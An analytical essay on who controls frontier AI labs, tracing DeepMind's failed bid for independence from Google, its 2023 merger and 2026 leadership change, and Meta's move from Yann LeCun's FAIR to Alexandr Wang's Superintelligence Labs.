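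The other is Parmy Olson, the journalist who later broke the news that the talks had failed. In *The Race for AI Supremacy*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), she said that DeepMind had approached people such as Barack Obama and Al Gore about joining the new organisation's board. Some of the people it approached agreed. In *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, a summary of her book for Next Big Idea Club, Olson also wrote that Google had at one point agreed to let DeepMind go.

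It is much less clear why the deal collapsed. Suleyman blamed the failure of Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a panel of outsiders meant to advise on sensitive uses of AI, with no power to block anything. AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google’s AI Ethics Panel* (2019) reported that Google shut it down in April 2019, about a week after announcing it and before it had met. Google employees had petitioned for the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on immigrants and LGBTQ people. Suleyman said Alphabet's leaders "basically just got cold feet" and expected a similar fiasco at an independent DeepMind.

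The council's failure may have been the last factor, but it can't have been the only one. Pichai had objected to losing control of AI well before the council was announced, and Mallaby gives that objection much more weight. Pichai may also have found the council's failure a convenient argument against a deal he already disliked.

In recalling the episode, Suleyman emphasized a campaign on Twitter and university campuses, while AIwire emphasized an uproar inside Google at the time. The difference matters because an independent DeepMind would have drawn its staff from the same community, so Alphabet's leaders had some grounds to worry that employees would reject outside board members they disliked.

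### What happened to DeepMind Health

While the larger negotiation continued, Google took over DeepMind's health division, DeepMind Health. Suleyman had set it up in February 2016 to build Streams, an app to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. By the end of 2017 he had signed agreements with four large hospitals in Britain's National Health Service.

The work involved sensitive patient records, so Suleyman created an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from health care and technology. He wrote in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". The information commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, later found that one of the partner hospitals had broken the law in handling patient data.

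Panel member Mike Bracken resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight. He had asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, defended it by saying that its members, unlike ordinary directors, owed no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

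In November 2018 news came out that DeepMind Health would move into a new Google division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It said that no contracts would move without the hospitals' consent and that Google still couldn't use the data for other products, so Suleyman may have kept his promise in a narrow sense. But the hospitals had signed up with a company that advertised its separation from Google.

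Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reported that Google then dissolved the panel, in the same month that it abandoned the external advisory council. Members of Huppert's panel could criticise the company in public, but this didn't help them prevent the panel's closure. They had no right to block the transfer, and nobody outside Google had a contract that guaranteed the panel's existence.

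DeepMind said that everyone had agreed to the move and that it would bring more resources. Hodson saw the move as evidence that Google could take over peripheral parts of DeepMind, and asked whether Google might do the same with AGI. At the time there was still good reason to treat AGI differently, because Google had interfered little with DeepMind's core research.

Suleyman was on leave by August 2019 after controversy over some of the projects he had led, according to *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019). DeepMind's spokeswoman said he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years". He left DeepMind later that year for a policy job at Google, founded his own AI company in 2022, and then joined Microsoft. *Book review* calls him the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, so his departure removed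 the main advocate of outside oversight while the talks continued.

### The end of the talks

DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the negotiations were over. Hassabis gave the news on a video call, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), which drew on Olson's report in the Wall Street Journal that May. Google had turned down options including a partial spin-out and a legal structure like a non-profit's, as Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021) also noted.

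*DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a news story on the same report, gives both sides' arguments. DeepMind's founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google replied that independence made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind.

Google's position makes more sense as a claim to DeepMind's future returns than as a response to money already spent, which was gone whatever Google decided. Google had covered DeepMind's losses for years, and a non-profit structure would have taken away most of what it could hope to get back.

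Oversight of DeepMind's work passed to Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. DeepMind had asked for a board on which Alphabet would hold a third of the seats, but it accepted one made up mostly of senior Google executives. Suleyman sat on the council, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was due to join. In its public statement, DeepMind said it had "explored different structures" and still had operational autonomy.

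### Page had the votes and Pichai decided

Mallaby writes that Page favoured the spin-out but left the decision to Pichai. Page was Pichai's boss until December 2019, and he and Brin together could elect Alphabet's whole board. Hassabis had as powerful an ally as any research leader in a large company could hope for, but he still did not get the spin-out.

| Step | Formal authority | Real authority | Result |
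|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of the 2014 sale | DeepMind's shareholders, who could refuse to sell | The founders, while other buyers were interested | Google promised an ethics board |
| Research programme, 2014–2019 | Google, then Alphabet, as the owner | Hassabis | Google interfered little |
| Term sheet of 2016 | Page and Alphabet's board | Pichai | DeepMind stayed in the group |
| Plan to leave | Google over contracts and intellectual property; employees over whether to resign | Divided, since each side could hurt the other | The founders stayed |
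| Transfer of DeepMind Health, 2018 | Alphabet | Google's management | Google absorbed the division |
| Spin-out with $15 billion | Page and Alphabet's board | Pichai | The deal collapsed |
| End of talks, 2021 | Pichai, as Alphabet's chief executive, and the board | Pichai | Google kept full ownership |

Page trusted Hassabis, who knew the field better, so Hassabis chose the direction of the research programme. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model of a distant boss.

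The model has only one specialist, but Page had two subordinates who wanted opposite things. By then Pichai knew Google's business better than Page did, and he ran the company that paid for DeepMind. *Book review* similarly concludes that Google's founders understood the future of AI better than Pichai did but weren't active enough to offset his focus on the nearer term. A controlling shareholder who steps back may therefore hand real authority to the chief executive rather than to the research leader.

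To overrule Pichai, Page would also have had to tell him that a technology Pichai considered essential now belonged to someone else, and then still rely on him to run Alphabet's main business.

Page's support may never have been very strong. He could have sympathised with one subordinate in private and let another refuse the spin-out. The evidence for his preference is mostly participants' memories of what he said in conversations years ago, and his actions are consistent with either strong or weak support. It is much better established that he and Brin had enough votes to approve the spin-out, because company filings record their voting power.

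The other accounts have similar weaknesses. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but Hassabis refused to be interviewed. Olson's 2021 report relied on people familiar with the plans. Suleyman spoke on the record, but he had been one of the main negotiators and was promoting a book about the need to contain AI. These sources agree that DeepMind wanted independence and that Google refused it, but they are much weaker evidence about anyone's motives. DeepMind's own statement comes close to confirming both the request and the refusal.

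### Whether a better structure would have helped

Hassabis has since come to think that safety "isn't about governance structures". In his view, influence over decisions as they come up matters more, and an independent laboratory without enough computing power would lack the influence that a person inside Google can have.

DeepMind's history partly supports him. The 2015 safety board didn't make AI development safer, and may have sped up the creation of a competitor. A nine-member board couldn't have stopped OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT in 2022 either. The $15 billion that once looked generous is about 3% of the estimated maximum value of Anthropic's recent computing agreements. An independent DeepMind would have needed far more money by then, and whoever supplied it could have asked for control in return.

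But Hassabis has an obvious reason to prefer this view, since he failed to get the structures and stayed at Google. Personal influence also lasts only as long as the people it depends on keep their jobs. Page's sympathy helped DeepMind less once Pichai ran Alphabet, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post in 2026 to become the unit's chairman. Someone who wants a safety decision to hold after they leave needs to put it in a form that binds their successor.

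The opposite reading is that the founders asked for the right things too late. In 2013 they could refuse to sell, and other buyers wanted the company. After the sale they owned neither the shares nor the technology, and every proposal depended on Google being willing to give up something it already had. On this view, a laboratory should agree on its board, its rights over its models and its funding before a sale closes.

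Negotiating before the sale would not have been enough by itself, because the one board DeepMind did secure that way met only once. The founders were best placed to enforce the promise, but they now worked for Google and were waiting for their own payments from the sale. A stronger contract would have needed an enforcer outside Google, such as a trustee who could go to court if the board stopped meeting.

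Google might have refused to buy on those terms. *Book review* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent laboratory could raise enough money, though with difficulty. In 2013 nobody had done it, and Hassabis disliked fundraising. Any contract that protected DeepMind's independence would also have needed to guarantee its supply of chips.

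## Google DeepMind from the 2023 merger to the 2026 reorganisation

In April 2023, two years after ending the talks on DeepMind's independence, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group in California. Demis Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which then built Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. The merger gave him many more researchers and much more computing power, but also made him responsible for supplying AI models for Google's products. Over the next three years, control of Gemini passed to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu.

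| Fact | April 2023 to August 2026 | Since 5 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the votes | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together had a majority | The same |
| Whom the research leader reported to | Hassabis reported to Sundar Pichai | Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai |
| Who controlled computing and money | Pichai; DeepMind competed with Google's cloud division for chips | The same |
| The disagreement | How far to put Gemini and products ahead of other research | None is public |
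| Who prevailed | Pichai and Brin, although Hassabis says he chose to step back | – |

The August arrangement appears to be still in place as of December 2026.

### What Hassabis gained and gave up

Before the merger, Google ran DeepMind as a separate company inside Alphabet. Patel, who interviewed Hassabis for The Verge in 2023, linked Pichai's decision to end this arrangement with the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT and a renewed threat from Microsoft in search.

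Pichai and Hassabis announced in *Google DeepMind* that Hassabis would lead the development of Google's most capable AI systems, using Google's computing resources. He also took charge of researchers from the group that had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. The unit later grew to more than 6,000 people, according to Briefly's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is steering Google's AI*, a digest of a press profile.

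In exchange, Hassabis gave up his unit's separation from the rest of the company. Pichai wanted its research to power Google's next products. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that they would work closely with the product divisions, and a vice president of product joined his leadership team. Neither man mentioned the independent board or the limits on Google's use of the technology that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for.

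Hassabis didn't get full control of Gemini either. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, became the company's chief scientist and reported to Pichai. Dean's first big project was a series of models that could handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. This became Gemini, the new unit's most important project, so one of the project's leaders reported to Hassabis's boss. Kavukcuoglu led a new scientific board that oversaw the unit's research.

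Hassabis's position got stronger in 2024. That April, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that all the teams building AI models in Google Research, a separate division, would move to DeepMind, giving product teams a single source of models. Constantin (2026) writes in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Hassabis had demanded and won more control after a botched image-generation launch that year, which would fit this change.

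But a parent company can't leave alone a laboratory that builds all its important models. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Google planned capital spending of up to $205 billion in 2026 to support its AI ambitions. Its free cash flow, the money left after such spending, had turned negative for the first time since Google went public in 2004, according to *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026). With that much money at stake, any chief executive would want to know what the laboratory was doing, much as the theory predicts.

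DeepMind's researchers had to queue for chips. Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) attributed this to the success of Google's computing business, which had deals to share its chips with companies such as Anthropic and Meta. Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google largely to get computing power, and twelve years later his researchers were competing for it with Google's customers, including a leading rival.

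### How Gemini passed to Kavukcuoglu

Job titles were slow to catch up with who was running Gemini.

| Date | Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu | Dean |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Chief executive of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai | Head of research, under Hassabis | Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai |
| June 2025 | Unchanged | Also Google's chief AI architect, reporting to Pichai | Unchanged |
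| August 2026 | Chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet | Senior vice president in charge of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai | Left to found a company |

The best account of this period is Cai's *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Two of them said Hassabis began handing management of Gemini to deputies soon after the project started in 2023. Five said Kavukcuoglu had taken over model development more than a year before the August 2026 announcement.

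In 2025 Kavukcuoglu became chief AI architect, with the task of putting Gemini into Google's products, and moved from London to the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Four of Cai's sources said that some other DeepMind leaders then lost influence. Even before the move, Kavukcuoglu rather than Hassabis was DeepMind's main contact with Google Cloud, the company's biggest source of AI revenue. Google is short of chips, and DeepMind and Google Cloud are the main users of them, so this role gave Kavukcuoglu a lot of practical power.

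Hassabis and his employers also seem to have wanted somewhat different things. Cai writes that DeepMind under Hassabis pursued a wider range of research than its rivals, and that he had worked against some projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue. His allies at Google deny that he neglected the business. No public account describes Pichai overruling him on a particular decision after 2023, so any judgement about who prevailed rests on the unit's general direction.

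### What Sergey Brin changed

Brin sits on Alphabet's board and has about a quarter of the shareholder votes, but no executive post. He came out of retirement to help with Google's AI work and by 2026 was closely involved with Gemini. When asked at an event that June how he divided responsibilities with Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis, he said he would "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the team, sometimes disruptively, while Kavukcuoglu organised the groups and got them to deliver, The Straits Times reported. Kavukcuoglu's desk is next to Brin's, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*, which summarises a press report based on a dozen sources.

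Cai has the most specific evidence of what Brin did. In April 2026, Brin told hundreds of employees at a town hall that DeepMind had to move faster, and in the following months he urged key staff to commit fully to Gemini. One source said he used his standing as a co-founder to push resources towards areas such as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help. One source also said Brin backed Kavukcuoglu. Google declined to answer questions about Brin's involvement.

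That is good evidence that Brin changed priorities, but weaker evidence that he changed how chips were allocated, since the claim about resources comes from one anonymous person. There is no public record of him ordering a training run or blocking a release.

Brin's presence in the office seems to explain his influence better than his votes do. Page had slightly more votes, and they didn't win DeepMind its independence. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an engineer who called Brin "incredibly hands-on" and said they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area. A Google spokesperson responded that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View.

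This partly fits the prediction that a research leader loses influence when a founder starts working on AI every day. But Brin seems to have strengthened one specialist at the expense of another. He didn't need to judge every training method himself if he could work beside someone who did. The evidence for the prediction is also weaker because Hassabis had started withdrawing from Gemini in 2023 and may have lost influence over it even without Brin.

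Voting power may still matter indirectly, because Pichai answers to a board that Brin and Page together control. Pichai could much more easily ignore the same suggestions from an adviser without that power.

### The announcement of 5 August 2026

In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu would run the unit as a senior vice president, in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Google did not name a new chief executive for the unit, but a spokesperson told Cai that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on its major decisions.

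The role of Google DeepMind's chair is less clear. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* pointed out that the unit hadn't traditionally had a chair separate from its executives. Hassabis will advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders and work with Pichai on AGI strategy. Neither man's message gives Hassabis the power to block a model or assign chips. He now has mainly influence at DeepMind, and he has argued that influence over decisions matters more than governance structures.

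Dean's departure became public on the same day. After 27 years at Google, he left to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Three other prominent Google researchers joined him, including Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work with him. Google is investing in the company and will supply it with computing power. A spokesperson told Axios that Dean's move and Hassabis's were unconnected. Nolan reported Dean's explanation that a team outside a public company can make choices that aren't purely in the company's financial interest.

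### Whether Hassabis chose to go

Hassabis told staff that he was handing over daily operations to concentrate on the "big picture" as AGI came closer. He also wanted to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, which he continues to lead. He wrote that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, as it had been for a while.

Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking likewise told Albergotti that the change had been at least a year in the making, that nobody forced him out, and that he had struggled to find satisfaction in being a technology executive. OODA Loop's summary instead describes executives growing frustrated with him.

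Both accounts could be true. If Hassabis prefers science to product launches, he may have been happy to leave a job in which his bosses wanted more launches. The claim that he demanded more control in 2024 does not fit easily with a simple loss of interest, but two more years of running the organisation could have changed his mind. His motives matter less to the question of who controls the strategy than the reporting line, because his successor reports to the same person he did. Pichai had also given that successor a direct line to himself fourteen months earlier.

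### The engineers' account and Google's denial

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Mountain View and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step" in a trend already under way. Another said Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting, and said that much of DeepMind's leadership would stay in London and that the unit would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

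The public facts about Gemini favour the engineers. Kavukcuoglu, who has the final say on the model, works in California. Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important coding project, has also moved there from Britain, according to The Straits Times. Many leaders remain in London, but the people who matter most to Google's flagship model increasingly work elsewhere.

There was also a practical reason to move the Gemini leaders to one site. After the merger, the former Brain and DeepMind researchers kept working on separate continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places. A company could make the move for that reason alone, but the effect on London's influence would be the same.

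Research autonomy is harder to judge. Three of Cai's sources said that staff under some of the departing leaders had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams. If the teams are still working on their own projects in a year or two, Google's claim will be much more credible. At a meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that daily work would not change, but that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure.

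### The AI responsibility team

Later that month, the Wall Street Journal broke the news that Google would also move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, which had about 90 members, into its global affairs division. The newspaper had seen an internal email and staff discussions, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises its report. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the reorganisation to early September.

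The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and studied how chatbots affect users psychologically. Global affairs handles lobbying and public policy. Some members feared they would lose access to the work of Gemini's developers and so wouldn't know which risks to look for. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them contribute to the safety of its models.

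Google argued the opposite in 2024, when Pichai moved the responsible AI teams in Google Research into DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". If being close to the developers was an advantage then, Google should explain why it no longer is, which it has not done in its public statement.

The move could make it easier for the testers to deliver bad news, since a team that reports to the head of DeepMind is checking its own boss's models. But a lobbying division has its own reasons to dislike bad news about Google's products, which makes it an unlikely source of independence. A separate reporting line also helps only if the testers still get access to the models early enough for their findings to matter.

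Other research teams remained in DeepMind, and other parts of Google also work on safety, so some headlines overstated the change by calling the group Google's AI safety team. Google confirmed the reasoning behind the move, but there seems to be no public account of what has happened to the team's access or findings since September. The clearest evidence in this episode of who decides is that management refused transfers to researchers who asked to stay with the laboratory.

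### Did tighter control produce better models?

One executive told Albergotti that people at Google expected the new management to speed up AI development. Judging by the timeline, they appear to have been right.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 briefly overtakes rival models |
| May 2026 | Google announces Gemini 3.5 Pro for release in June |
| June and July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro misses its release dates |
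| 5 August 2026 | Google reorganises DeepMind |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place on Artificial Analysis's index |
| 18 November 2026 | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon, which ranks third |

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reported the October result in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), when only selected users had access to the model. DeepMind had missed deadlines over the summer, but Neon was its fourth model in seven weeks.

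But Carbon took the lead only twelve weeks after the reorganisation, and Nolan reported that Google had already begun training Gemini 4 by early August. Hassabis praised the progress on Gemini 4 in the message in which he gave up his job. Much of the work that made the model good must have started under the old arrangement.

Kavukcuoglu was in charge of the models under both the old and new arrangements. He oversaw development when Gemini 3 succeeded, when Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, and when Gemini 4 took the lead. Bergen and Purnell (2025) described in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’* how Google's new software and deals were already reassuring investors in November 2025. Earlier, Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* credited Google with coming from behind to lead some benchmarks under Kavukcuoglu. If he deserves credit for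 the recovery, he probably also deserves some of the blame for the delays.

The delays don't clearly support tighter control. Gemini 3.5 Pro lagged in internal tests of skills such as coding, and one engineer traced the problem to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. That summer, Pichai also gave Kavukcuoglu the job of putting Gemini into Google's products. If the engineer is right, DeepMind missed the importance of coding partly because it was so focused on Google's existing business.

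Two of Cai's sources, however, blamed a shortage of computing and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders for leaving too few resources for coding. Giving one person the final say could well help. Cloud executives also expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over chips. Four sources added that Google's bureaucracy slowed its releases, and a new boss can change release procedures much faster than he can train a new model. So the reorganisation may have helped Google finish and ship Gemini 4, though it can't explain why the model was strong.

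Google was making other changes at the same time. Pichai had promised more chips, and the company had set up a special team to catch up in coding. Woo's *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team Amid Struggle to Catch Up*, apparently written before August, reports that Google was already revamping that team. Companies also tend to reorganise when results are bad, and unusually bad results often improve whatever management does. An engineer told Nolan that Google usually responded to a failing project with a huge reorganisation and a "reallocation of compute". If Google did both here, the extra chips might have helped more than the new reporting lines.

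The first model that Google both plans and trains under the new arrangement will be a better test, but one company's results still can't show how its models would have turned out under Hassabis.

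## Meta: from FAIR to Superintelligence Labs

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chair and chief executive, and he has enough votes to elect its board by himself, so a research leader who convinces him doesn't have to convince anyone else. At Alphabet, Demis Hassabis had a sympathetic founder above him but still lost because the chief executive disagreed.

Yann LeCun and Alexandr Wang have both held senior AI posts under Mark Zuckerberg. LeCun, one of the best-known scientists in the field, spent twelve years at Meta with great freedom over his own research but little say over the company's products. Wang, a start-up founder with no research career, took charge of all of Meta's AI in 2025 because Zuckerberg trusted him.

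### What LeCun could decide

Facebook, as Meta was then called, hired LeCun in December 2013 to set up a laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR). LeCun had pioneered the neural networks that computers use to recognise images, and he kept his professorship at New York University. FAIR's researchers could publish their results and give away their code. They produced PyTorch, a free toolkit that much of the field now uses to build AI models. This openness helped Facebook recruit academics, and it carried little commercial risk while nobody could turn the papers into a rival product.

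The researchers also worked without product deadlines, as TBPN Digest's *Will Brown breaks down Meta's AI talent raid* (2025) notes. But laboratories with this freedom usually don't make product decisions. LeCun stopped managing FAIR in 2018 and became chief AI scientist, a post that let him do research and argue for his views in public.

FAIR researchers built the first Llama language model, released in February 2023. That same month Zuckerberg created a separate product group for generative AI, which built Llama 2, 3 and 4. LeCun has said that he had only a very indirect role in the first Llama and that he argued for publishing the weights of the second. As chief AI scientist, he could therefore influence whether Meta released a flagship model's weights, but he wasn't in charge of building the model. Before the changes of 2025, he reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer.

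LeCun also thought Meta was betting on the wrong technology. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. In his view this can't lead to human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by watching the world and acting in it. He wanted to build "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict how a physical situation will change, then use those predictions to plan. Small (2026) reports in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* that LeCun calls language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

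Zuckerberg let LeCun pursue world models at FAIR and reportedly liked the work, but he put most of the company's effort into language models. The progress of language models since then suggests this was the better commercial choice, though it doesn't settle LeCun's longer-term claim.

### Llama 4 and the search for a new leader

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it was poorly received. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Zuckerberg soon afterwards, he pointed out that one version, Maverick, was 35th on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. Zuckerberg answered that it had been a very good year for open models overall.

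Outsiders also accused Meta of gaming Llama 4's test results. The Decoder reported that LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran the product group, had earlier attributed the gaps to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news. LeCun's account calls for some caution because he wasn't on the Llama 4 team and was leaving the company, but he had little to gain by making up a story that would embarrass a company where he had worked for twelve years.

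He is also the main source for how Zuckerberg reacted. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". Small adds that Zuckerberg sidelined the whole generative AI group. Zuckerberg put it more gently in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, a September 2025 interview, where he said Meta hadn't been on course to reach the frontier, so he had decided to "take a step back and build a new lab".

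Zuckerberg found Wang, the leader of Superintelligence Labs, by asking him for advice. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells the story from a podcast the two recorded together. Zuckerberg messaged Wang in April 2025, and they spoke for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. The memo recommended a small team of exceptional people and a willingness to start from scratch.

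Wang was 28 and ran Scale AI, which he had co-founded to label and prepare training data for AI developers. He had never led a research laboratory, but he knew the leading ones as customers, and Zuckerberg wanted someone who could persuade their researchers to leave.

### A $14.3 billion stake without votes

The deal took five or six weeks from that first call, according to 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview with Wang. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Business Recorder's *Meta finalizes $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI* ranked the deal as Meta's second-largest, after WhatsApp. The price was well above Meta's free cash flow for that quarter, which was $8.5 billion according to VectorShift, a software company that summarises financial results.

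That money bought Meta a minority, non-voting stake in Scale, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). In its accounts, Meta treated itself as having no significant influence over Scale's operations. The structure avoided the regulatory risk of a full acquisition, according to a CNBC report cited in The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025). Zuckerberg's main aim was to hire Wang, who brought several colleagues with him. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, so he still had a formal say in Scale's affairs after the deal, which Meta did not.

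At Meta, Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg, according to Particle.news' *Meta Takes 49% Stake in Scale AI With $14.3 Billion Investment*. On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, which included FAIR, the teams that built models and AI products, and a new lab for the next generation of models. *Mark Zuckerberg's memo explaining what Alexandr Wang will be running at Meta* named Wang chief AI officer and head of the whole organisation, and listed eleven researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fortune (2025) reported rumours of $100 million pay offers and quoted OpenAI's chief research officer comparing the recruitment to a home break-in.

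### LeCun's last months

LeCun now reported to Wang, who was less than half his age and had never worked as a researcher. In July 2025 Zuckerberg also named Shengjia Zhao, who had recently worked at OpenAI, as chief scientist of Superintelligence Labs. LeCun kept his own title, but it now covered only FAIR. Wang reorganised the laboratories again in August, and by then he oversaw thousands of people, according to Fortune (2025).

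In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in Superintelligence Labs. FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure teams lost people while the new laboratory kept its staff, which shows that Meta was protecting the new laboratory's work. The total doesn't show how many of the jobs were at FAIR. In a memo to employees, reproduced on the site invest24, Meta said the cuts were meant to help the organisation "move faster" and promised to keep hiring.

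LeCun announced in November that he was leaving, and he set up Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs to work on alternatives to large language models. In his January interview, he conceded that Wang, his former manager, "learns fast" but complained that Wang had no experience of research or of what attracts and repels researchers (Ngo, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*).

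He also said that Wang had never directed his work. "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," he said, a remark The Decoder used as its headline. He had real authority without formal authority, but only over his own research. His reputation could stop a manager from assigning him to language models, but it couldn't get him the chips and staff to make world models Meta's main project, and he had to raise money elsewhere to pursue them.

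### How Zuckerberg and Wang worked together

Wang put his best recruits in a group called TBD Lab. *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge*, a Financial Times article on the newspaper's Chinese site, FT中文网, describes about 100 handpicked researchers in a secure part of Meta's headquarters that requires a special badge. Wang had unusual autonomy and secrecy, but Zuckerberg had an office in the same secure area, so Wang's autonomy was from the rest of the company rather than from Zuckerberg.

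A Meta insider told Big Technology that Zuckerberg "went founder mode" and became singularly focused on getting the group computing power and talent. Zuckerberg also tests the products himself. He said in *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), the transcript of his joint podcast with Wang, that Meta's AI agent watches him train in mixed martial arts and coaches him between rounds. When he called this his favourite test of the product, Wang replied that he hadn't known it was one, "so noted". They were joking, but a research team would have good reason to make sure that a feature the CEO tests himself works.

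At the end of 2025 Zuckerberg and Wang discussed how much to spend on computing. Zuckerberg recalled that the sum was perhaps $100 billion or $200 billion, and Meta had not yet seen the models the money was for. He said he asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. The figure was off the cuff, but Witman puts Meta's expected capital spending for 2026 at $130–145 billion, up from $72.2 billion in 2025.

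Wang said that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, took him aside many times at an executive gathering in Hawaii to tell him that the model had to work and that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". The headline of *亚历山大王首次自曝*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, described this as a warning of bankruptcy, which goes well beyond the words Wang recalled.

By Wang's account, Li, Meta's finance chief, was pressing the research leader to succeed, and he doesn't describe her blocking or delaying the spending. She may well have argued with Zuckerberg in private, but because he holds a majority of the shareholder votes, she had nobody else to appeal to.

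### Weak models, then Muse

Wang's first models were disappointing given how much Meta had spent. Peers, in *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market*, writes that the New York Times reported a delay in March 2026. Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, came out on 8 April. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's spending.

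Muse Spark made Meta competitive again but did not put it ahead of its rivals. Wang admitted that the model trailed them in coding, and several employees told the Financial Times that staff who were asked to try it for software work still preferred Anthropic's Claude. One former employee said that Wang and Zuckerberg had "set a pretty low bar" for it. An attempt to write an entirely new training codebase had run into trouble, so the team reused code and data from Llama 4. Wang's suggestion that they had built the model "from scratch" annoyed some people who had worked on Llama.

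The personal agent did better. Nat Friedman, a senior executive who had joined with Wang, had been experimenting with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks for its user. He told Wang he thought it had real potential. According to 虎嗅网's translation, Wang said they put this view into a memo to Meta's board, built a prototype in one or two weeks from February 2026, and then spent seven months making it reliable. A team of fewer than 200 people listed over a hundred abilities, then trained and tested the agent on each.

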